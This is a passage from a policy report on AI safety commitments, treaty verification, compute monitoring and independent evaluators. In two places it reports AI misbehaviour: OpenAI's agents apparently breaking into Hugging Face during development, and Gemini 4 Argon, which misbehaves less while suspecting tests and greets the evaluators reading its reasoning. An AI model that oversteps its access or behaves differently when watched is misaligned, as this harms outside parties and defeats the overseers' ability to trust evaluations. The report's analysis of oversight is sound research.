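| Company | White House commitments (evidence to end of 2024) | SaferAI (July 2025) | AI Safety Index (December 2025) |
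|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | D |

The raters disagree most clearly about Google and Meta. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, while the other two put Google ahead, the expert panel by a full grade. A company can write a decent framework and still seem careless to people who look at the rest of its conduct. The raters also disagree about whether OpenAI or Anthropic did best, but only by a few points. A gap of one indicator in 30 between them means little, since the two White House scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgements.

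The first column measures whether a company documented things it had promised, many of them fairly easy, while the second measures its policy against a standard it never promised to meet. The difference between 80 and 35 per cent therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's behaviour got worse in half a year. For a negotiator, the first kind of score is the better guide to whether a company keeps its word, despite its flaws. The second kind is more useful for deciding what to ask the company to promise next.

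### Three promises with dates

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, over the next four years. It set up a team for this under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

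OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". After US senators asked about the pledge, Altman wrote in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the pledge for a single team.

OpenAI has a point about the team, because it said in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But "safety efforts" can include filtering abusive messages, which has little to do with controlling a superintelligence. The promise is also much smaller than it sounds, because it covered only compute "secured to date". If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, it promised 20 units by July 2027, or an average of five a year. If it was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, it could keep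 the promise with half of one per cent of that year's compute. The team's experience suggests that OpenAI was not giving alignment the priority it had announced. But the four years have not ended and OpenAI gave no figures in its replies, so nobody outside the company can establish that it broke the promise as written.

Google fell short of its White House commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under those commitments, it had promised to report on all significant new public releases within their scope, including the results of safety tests. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and made it free to the public within days, but did not publish a report until 16 April, 22 days after the release. The report was short, and critics complained that it contained little detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating its Seoul commitments too.

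Google replied that the March version was an "experimental" release, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it was honouring its public commitments. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for the report, so read literally, Google kept its promise when it published one in late April. That reading would make the promise nearly useless, because people need to know about a model's dangers while they are deciding whether to use it. Calling a release experimental also seems irrelevant once anyone can use it. Google had scored six out of seven for public reporting in the White House study, whose evidence ended less than three months earlier, so even a good recent record was only a rough guide to what it would do when in a hurry.

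Anthropic's promise was the most ambitious of the three. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company committed to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its models became too capable for the safety measures it had ready. It had also earned the study's only real point for insider threats. But in May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that needed its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders.

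In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Under version 3.0, it would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" if competitors were racing ahead.

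Anthropic announced the change openly, and its policy had always allowed for amendments, so the new version was closer to a lawful exit from a treaty than to secret cheating. Kaplan's argument may be right, since a pause by one careful company could leave the lead to a less careful one. But the original pledge mattered mainly because it was supposed to hold when competitors were racing ahead, and Kaplan's reason for the change is the one we would expect from a commitment problem. Anthropic still chose to delay a training run in November 2026, which shows that it can pause without being obliged to.

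### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

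- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone else

The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that codifying the measures might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If the companies treat the accord as a substitute for regulation and Amodei treats it as a first step towards regulation, they may later disagree about what they agreed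 to.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on five. The table lists them as reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and adds a suggestion for how to check whether each was met.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of its head, its size and its start date |
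| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, a signed contract and a list of what it may examine |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates in it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, and a dated decision that adopts them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is complying | A dated record that the meeting took place |

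These promises are better than most from 2023 because each has a date and describes a recognisable event. However, only the roadmap has to be public. A company could hire an auditor in secret, leaving outsiders as uncertain as they would be about a secret insider threat programme. The last promise is almost impossible to break, because the company only has to aim to hold a meeting.

A company could also meet the deadlines without changing much. It could rename an existing safety team, or hire an auditor on 30 December to read a single policy document. The auditor would not have to finish by any set date. A stricter reading of the accord would require an auditor who has no other large contracts with the company, can examine its unreleased models, and reports directly to the board. The accord's wording supports some of this, because it asks for an "independent" auditor who assesses whether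 the controls are working, but it does not specify who will judge that independence. Anyone who plans to score the companies in January should decide before the deadline whether an unnamed auditor counts.

Several signatories probably already had most of what the accord requires. OpenAI had a safety committee by 2024, and some companies already have outside evaluators working inside them. Suppose a company that takes the accord seriously would meet the December deadlines with probability 0.95, and a company that doesn't would still meet them with probability 0.85. If the negotiator starts with a 0.6 probability that the company is serious, meeting the deadlines raises it only to about 0.63, while missing them lowers it to about 0.33. The deadlines are therefore a good way to identify a company that won't make even a small effort, but they reveal little about whether a company would accept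 a serious sacrifice.

Nvidia is an odd fit for the accord because it mainly sells chips, and the accord is about training and deploying frontier models. Wang and colleagues criticised the 2023 commitments for applying the same terms to companies with very different businesses, and recommended tailoring each promise to what a company does. Jensen Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, also resigned before the first deadline, so his successor has to carry out Huang's promise.

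The public can at least read the accord. The administration has also set up a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models under an executive order of June 2026, but the framework for that process was confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), organised by an advocacy group, asked Trump to publish it. Outsiders cannot judge whether companies have kept their commitments without seeing the terms.

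### When a pledge becomes a duty

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made several of these promises compulsory for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights, including from their own staff. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Google would have found it much harder to defend its 22-day delay in publishing such a report if the law had applied in March 2025.

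Under SB 53, a company still writes most of its own rules. It may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law would penalise a company that left the promise in its framework and ignored it. This gives companies a reason to write frameworks that are vague or easy to follow.

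In February 2026, weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed this one could not. A dispute over a voluntary pledge could have gone on indefinitely, but California's attorney general can take a suspected breach of SB 53 to court.

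The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A company that thought it had an even chance of being caught would expect to lose at most $500,000 per violation, far less than it would lose by releasing a major model a month late. The bad publicity from a court case might worry it more.

The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules a year later and can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

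The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that explains in more detail how a developer can comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The Illinois audit law will make outside audits compulsory in January 2028, so a company that hires an auditor this December because it promised to may then be legally required to keep using one.

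## What monitoring and verification can show

A clean report from inspectors who visit State B's data centres, like one from an auditor, is reassuring only if they would probably have noticed a problem. The inspectors' conclusions can also go well beyond what they saw.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a counterpart does, such as a satellite photograph of a new data centre. Verification means using that information to judge whether the counterpart is keeping its promise, for example by working out whether the chips in the building could have trained a model above B's compute threshold. A government can monitor a counterpart extensively but still verify very little, because photographs of a data centre's roof don't show what the chips inside are computing. The government has to trust the counterpart about whatever nobody has checked.

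Dong Ting, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that rivals should cooperate before they rebuild trust, not after, as diplomats often say. Dong notes that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to depend on the other's good intentions. But Dong says Beijing cannot separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Beijing won't accept inspectors' findings if it thinks they work for its rival.

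### What twenty inspections can find

Suppose State B has declared 100 data centres and is breaking its training limit at five of them. Inspectors pick 20 sites at random, and they always recognise a breach when they visit one. The chance that they miss all five is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

because the first bad site has 80 chances in 100 of being among those they skip, the next has 79 in 99, and so on. They therefore have a 0.68 chance of finding at least one. If B were cheating at a single site, they would have only a 0.20 chance of finding it. To have a 0.95 chance of catching a B that cheats at five, they would need to visit 45.

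Inspectors also raise false alarms. Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.10 probability that B is in breach, and a compliant B has a 0.05 chance of setting off an alarm, perhaps because of a faulty meter or a lost record. Out of 1,000 states like B, 100 are in breach, and the inspectors catch 68 of them. Of the 900 compliant states, 45 also set off an alarm.

probability of breach after an alarm = 68 / (68 + 45) ≈ 0.60

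probability of breach after a clean result = 32 / (32 + 855) ≈ 0.04

Four in ten alarms would be false, so governments need to agree on a standard of proof before the first alarm. They can also inspect the suspect site again. If a second visit would confirm a real breach with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.05, confirmation raises the probability of a breach from 0.60 to 0.96. This works only if the second check is independent of the first, since another reading from the same faulty meter adds nothing.

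Inspecting more often makes a clean record more convincing, but it has the less obvious drawback of making each alarm less convincing. If inspectors draw a new random 20 sites every quarter, they have a 0.99 chance of catching a B that cheats all year at five sites, but a compliant B now has a 0.19 chance of at least one false alarm. The probability of breach is only about 0.001 after a clean year, and 0.37 if there is an alarm at some point in the year.

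All of this assumes that the 100 declared sites are the only ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, splits verification into four jobs:

- confirming that B produced its declared models and outputs as it claims
- confirming that those models have the required properties
- accounting for all the computing done at known data centres
- confirming that there are no hidden data centres

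A state that wants to avoid detection would cheat wherever detection is least likely, so the whole system is only as effective as the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 0.68 chance of catching a breach at declared sites but only a 0.2 chance of discovering a hidden one, the analyst should use 0.2. The probability of a breach after a clean result would then be 0.09 instead of 0.04.

### What can be checked now

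*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), by a large group led from the University of Oxford, is the most thorough survey of what governments could verify. It finds that they could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on data centres within a few years. Verifying some other activities, especially the behaviour of mobile AI-enabled devices such as weapons, faces both technical and political barriers. The survey also finds that research and policy decisions made soon could make later agreements cheaper to verify and less of a security risk.

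| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

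These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and military use of the computers under inspection, but they are still expert judgements about equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet. The three rows about sharing and emergencies apply fairly well to the US–China dialogue and incident channel. State B's training limit falls under the data centre row, so on this estimate B could not prove today that it was keeping its promise.

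### From satellites to whistleblowers

Satellite images and electricity data can support the claim that B has no very large hidden data centre. A government can collect satellite images without the other side's help, which is why much Cold War monitoring relied on them. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that facilities with the computing capacity of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips ("H100-equivalents") are still mostly detectable. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings.

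That figure depends on a single open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed the few smaller ones in the sample. Intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site, and researchers have hardly studied how much concealment would change it. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the upper end difficult to hide. Electricity records help to narrow the search, but a steady 10-megawatt load might also come from a cryptocurrency mine. RAND treats satellite images as a supplement to its six main layers of verification.

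A register of chips supports a different claim, that B's chips are where B says they are. It has an advantage over searching for buildings because few companies make the necessary parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include a register of chip locations. New chips are easier to register than those already sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work would still leave about a million chips without a known owner, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

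On-site inspection can confirm that a declared building contains the declared chips and that none have left. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that inspectors could start immediately, by counting chips and installing cameras. Later, the chips might report their rough location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but they would need much better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. In the simplest case, inspectors watch B switch the chips off and make sure they stay off. If the chips are running, though, inspectors can't see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a new model.

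Auditors have to check what the chips computed to support the claim that none took part in a forbidden training run. One method, compute accounting, works like a financial audit. B keeps a record of what its chips did, and the auditors re-run a sample of the recorded jobs on a computer both sides trust. They then add up the hours they have confirmed and check whether the remaining hours could be enough for a forbidden run.

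For example, a site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the auditors can account for 7 million of them. If the chips run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the missing 200,000 chip-hours amount to about 2.8 × 10²³ operations. If B promised to stay under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, that month's missing chip-hours would not be enough to break the promise. But four months of similar gaps would exceed the limit, so the auditors would have to keep a running total across months.

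RAND's working paper describes three technical layers that could supply these records: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signals such as power use. Until engineers do much more research, determined states could probably get around all three, so they aren't yet reliable. Some of that research has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system for re-running computations on one rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing is testing other equipment against a government-funded team that tries to defeat it and publishes the failures as well as the successes. Amodo builds this hardware, so it benefits from optimism about the field, but a published list of failures would be good evidence regardless.

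RAND's other three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They depend on people and need the least preparation. In principle, they could support almost any claim, including that nobody at a company has received an order to start a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, but RAND calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

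RAND's caution seems right. If 50 people know about a breach and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With ten people, it is 18%. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because a government that frightens one employee usually frightens the rest. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed people at dozens of facilities, yet the first senior defection came about seventeen years after Moscow signed the treaty. Interviewers would also have little success judging how honest people seem, so they would do better to ask several engineers separately what the data centre did in March and compare the answers with the electricity records.

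Several layers of verification can be much stronger than one. Two independent checks that each have a 68 per cent chance of catching a breach would together have a 90 per cent chance. They would also nearly double the false alarms, so inspectors would need a way to resolve cases where only one check flags a breach.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, has drafted a treaty that would use nearly all of these methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

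Computing times help explain the limit of 16 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 10,000 would take about three days. So the treaty can't rely on satellites that miss data centres with fewer than 10,000 chips. It depends on finding existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory, with the help of intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice "challenge" inspections.

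A fixed limit on computation would also weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third every year. After three years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 2.7 × 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually personal computers. MIRI considers that unacceptable, so it would also restrict research on better algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so inspectors could interview many of them. But a researcher can have an idea without using any chips, so the research restriction looks like the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

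The treaty's governing council would start with the United States and China as its only members. It would approve challenge inspections, and its decisions would require consensus. Read on its own, the consensus rule would let either government block an inspection of its own sites. The other could still use its satellites and spies, and would presumably draw conclusions from the refusal. MIRI accepts that there is currently no political will for the treaty and suggests building up to it in stages. Other proposals are less strict. Two of those in *How to Catch a GPU* would set the ban at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit, which would leave inspectors far fewer sites to check.

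### Why a pause gets harder to verify

More chips, like better algorithms, weaken an agreement over time. Companies would probably keep installing chips during a pause, so a government that cheated in the second year could move faster than one that cheated in the first. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works out how this affects verification.

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop developing more capable AI, while their total compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. The leader has to discover the breach and restart within that time, which shrinks as the pause continues even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

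Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and both go back to racing. If *p* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which means *p* ≥ 0.32. So monitoring can deter a cheat even if it usually fails. But a government that wants protection as well as deterrence should notice that, at this level of monitoring, a rival who tried anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

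As the time to respond gets shorter, monitors must work faster to keep *p* at 0.32, which costs more. Each country gets 1.5 more from cooperation than from a race (2.5 minus 1.0), so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Time to respond (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
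| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement could last until month 18.9, when the cost passes 1.5. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement could never start. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the agreement to month 25.5 by making cooperation more valuable. A one-month delay in restarting after a discovery would shorten it to month 14.8. Equal rivals have the least time, because a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost.

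The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration. Gan also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, although one could restart the race, and that a temporary lead is decisive. With the same inputs, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI better than top human experts. The general lesson doesn't depend on these choices. A treaty that guaranteed detection of any breach within ten months would be adequate at first but useless a year later, so its inspection schedule ought to tighten with time.

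### Proof that gives away secrets

Gan counts the money and staff that monitoring takes but not the information it reveals. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness needed to assure a rival of compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector who checks State B's data centre for a forbidden training run also learns where it is, which power lines feed it and how B guards its models. That information would help anyone who wanted to sabotage the building or steal what is inside. Two states can agree only if some level of openness would satisfy the inspector and still be safe for the state being inspected.

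A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks. In the earlier example, a refusal lowered the negotiator's estimated probability that B was sincere from 0.6 to 0.18, because we assumed a sincere B would rarely refuse. If a sincere B had secrets to protect and would refuse half the time, the estimate would fall only to 0.52.

Negotiators have sometimes avoided this problem by limiting inspectors to one narrow question. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the inspectors did this by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. The Open Skies Treaty let states fly over each other's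 territory, but it limited the cameras to an agreed resolution and allowed the country being overflown to inspect the aircraft first.

The AI equivalent might be a device that reports only whether a training run stayed under its limit. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both sides have examined and trust, where software could check B's records without showing them to anyone. But the two governments would have to verify that the data centre's chips and software worked as claimed, which is itself a large problem. They could work on it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research one of the more suitable areas for rivals to work on jointly, as Soviet and American scientists did in the Joint Verification Experiment. They also warn that a partner might use a joint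 project to learn secrets or plant a hidden weakness in the equipment.

In their 2023 article on dual-use technology, Vaynman and Volpe explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than others. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to tell them apart. If the technology is also spread throughout the armed forces and the economy, getting closer exposes more secrets. Arms control is least promising when both are true. The two missiles looked alike, but they were separate objects at known bases, and a neutron counter could tell them apart while revealing little else. AI has both problems, since businesses and armies can use the same chips and even the same model.

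### Humans in military decisions

The promise Bessent described after Shenzhen, that no major military operation should start without a human involved, is extremely hard to verify. A chip register would help little more than satellites, because software that recommends targets may need few chips and the promise doesn't limit chips. Inspectors could learn more inside a command post, but no general would let a rival's officers watch a real operation.

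China might instead invite American officers to an exercise in which a Chinese officer approves every strike. China would be willing to stage this whether it meant to keep the promise or planned to let software decide in wartime. If the probability of staging it were 0.98 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, the exercise would raise the probability that China meant to keep the promise from 0.6 to only 0.62.

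Records would be somewhat better. Dong suggests that AI systems could keep tamper-resistant logs of which model ran and what it did. Such a log might show that an officer approved 2,000 strikes in a day at an average of four seconds each, which would be strong evidence that the officer wasn't really deciding. But it would also show the other side how fast China's forces can fight and what they target, and each army would want to keep that information secret. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI in general has no equivalent of the neutron count, a physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept. Research into the inner workings of models may eventually provide one, but probably not one that shows whether a human was paying attention.

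If a government has promised that officers will approve strikes, defectors and intercepted messages might reveal that it ordered its forces to let software decide instead. Otherwise, outsiders can mostly check documents, such as whether each army has published a rule naming the rank of the officer who must approve a strike. An army could publish that rule and ignore it, but officers trained under it would notice if their orders changed, and a whistleblower could then report a specific violation.

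### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can give inspectors more access than armies can, because they have fewer secrets that would get people killed if revealed. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove certain confidential details.

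OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter a lot if the finding concerned a model OpenAI was about to release.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies because many problems begin long before a model is finished. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during development, so a test of the final model before release could not have caught the problem. Outsiders who see only the final model also can't tell whether the company's monitoring covers all its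 internal uses. Apollo is one of the groups that OpenAI let in, and it benefits if regulators accept this argument, but the Hugging Face example is a good one.

METR's first major report under the Anthropic arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows what publication rights allow an evaluator to disclose in practice. The report examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table describing the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

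That right is valuable because without it, readers could not tell a report with little evidence from one with a lot of evidence that they weren't allowed to see. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about Anthropic instead of trusting Anthropic itself, which is an improvement only if METR is independent and good at its job.

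SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is neither independent enough nor large enough to be one, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who could not audit people they had lived with or dated.

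Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and an evaluator wrongly reports one in 5 per cent of sound companies. If a strict evaluator would report a real problem 70 per cent of the time, its clean report lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 30 to 12 per cent. If a friendlier evaluator would report it only 30 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the estimate to 24 per cent. Gyges's objection is therefore a reason to discount METR's clean reports, but much less of a reason to discount its reports of problems, since a friendly evaluator would be unlikely to invent one. Gyges is right about authority, though, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

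### When a model suspects a test

An AI model may detect signs that a situation is artificial and then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators therefore have to worry that observing a model changes its behaviour, a problem that missile inspectors don't usually face.

On 13 October 2026, Apollo Research published its findings on Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved significantly less than earlier models, but it mentioned much more often that it might be in a test, and in its written reasoning it greeted the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo said the more frequent mentions of testing reduced its confidence in the improvement.

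Suppose a safe model passes a test with probability 0.95, and an unsafe model passes with probability 0.2 when it doesn't recognise the test and 0.9 when it does. If an unsafe model never recognises the test, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4.75 and raises the estimated probability that the model is safe from a prior of 0.6 to 0.88. If an unsafe model always recognises the test, the ratio is 1.06 and the estimate rises only to 0.61. If it recognises the test half the time, the estimate rises to 0.72.

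| Unsafe model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Probability of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Always | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Test awareness doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Gemini 4 Argon may really behave better than its predecessors, and a safe model could also detect a clumsy test. Evaluators can't measure test awareness just by counting how often a model mentions it, because a model might detect signs of a test without mentioning them. A failed test is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe, since a model that misbehaves when it detects signs of observation probably won't behave better when it detects none.

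A model's ability to recognise tests weakens one of the claims that governments would most like to verify. Scher and Thiergart explain how secure hardware could prove to both sides that the model tested was the one a company had deployed. The proof would still hold if the model had recognised the test, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Evaluators inside a company can partly avoid the problem by reading records of the model's real work, where there were fewer signs of a test.

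## Deciding whether a commitment was broken

After an inspector reports a possible breach, someone must decide whether the counterpart broke its commitment. A breach is an act that a commitment forbids, or a failure to do something it requires. Suppose State B has committed not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors then report two training runs of 6 × 10²³ operations each, the second starting from the weights the first produced.

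B could dispute the facts by denying that the second run took place. It could dispute what the text requires by admitting both runs but arguing that the limit applies to each separately. Or it could dispute who may decide by saying that the inspectors may count operations but not rule on a breach. Computer logs might settle the facts, but they can't show whether two linked runs count as one.

### How certain a government has to be

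The U.S. Department of State uses a small set of graded terms in its annual compliance report for 2024, dated April 2025.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the 2025 edition | Standard of proof it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, or non-compliance | The US has determined that a state acted against a binding agreement | Russia's biological weapons programme | Officials consider both the facts and the law settled |
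| Non-adherence | The same, for a promise that is not legally binding | North Korea's 2018 summit statement with Trump | The same |
| Compliance concern, or adherence concern | There is reason to believe a state broke its promise, but the facts or the law remain uncertain | Chinese military research on toxins | Reasonable suspicion |
| No finding of violation | The evidence does not support one | Burma's past nuclear work | The evidence falls short, which does not clear the state |

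The State Department attaches no probabilities to these terms, so the last column is an interpretation. Earlier administrations used finer grades of certainty. In January 1984, for example, President Reagan told Congress that one Soviet activity was "almost certainly" a violation and another was a "likely" violation.

A simple calculation shows why a government might want several grades. Let *p* be the probability that a breach took place, *F* the cost of acting on a false charge, and *M* the cost of letting a real breach pass. Acting is worthwhile when

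*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If leaving an agreement by mistake would do nine times as much harm as ignoring a real breach, a government should be more than 90 per cent sure of a breach before it leaves. A private question does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If that harm is only a ninth of the harm of ignoring a real breach, a probability above 10 per cent is enough to ask. The inspection alarm in the earlier example meant a 60 per cent chance of a breach, which would justify questions and a second visit but not withdrawal.

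A treaty can also make a breach easier to prove by requiring a state to account for its activities. The State Department assessed that Iran did not build a nuclear weapon in 2024, so Iran had not broken that part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at two undeclared sites, and Iran had not given a credible explanation for them. The State Department could call this failure to cooperate a violation of Iran's duty to accept inspections, and did so, without proving what Iran had done at the sites. An AI agreement could require B to account for its chip-hours and treat a large unexplained gap as a breach, whatever B did with the chips.

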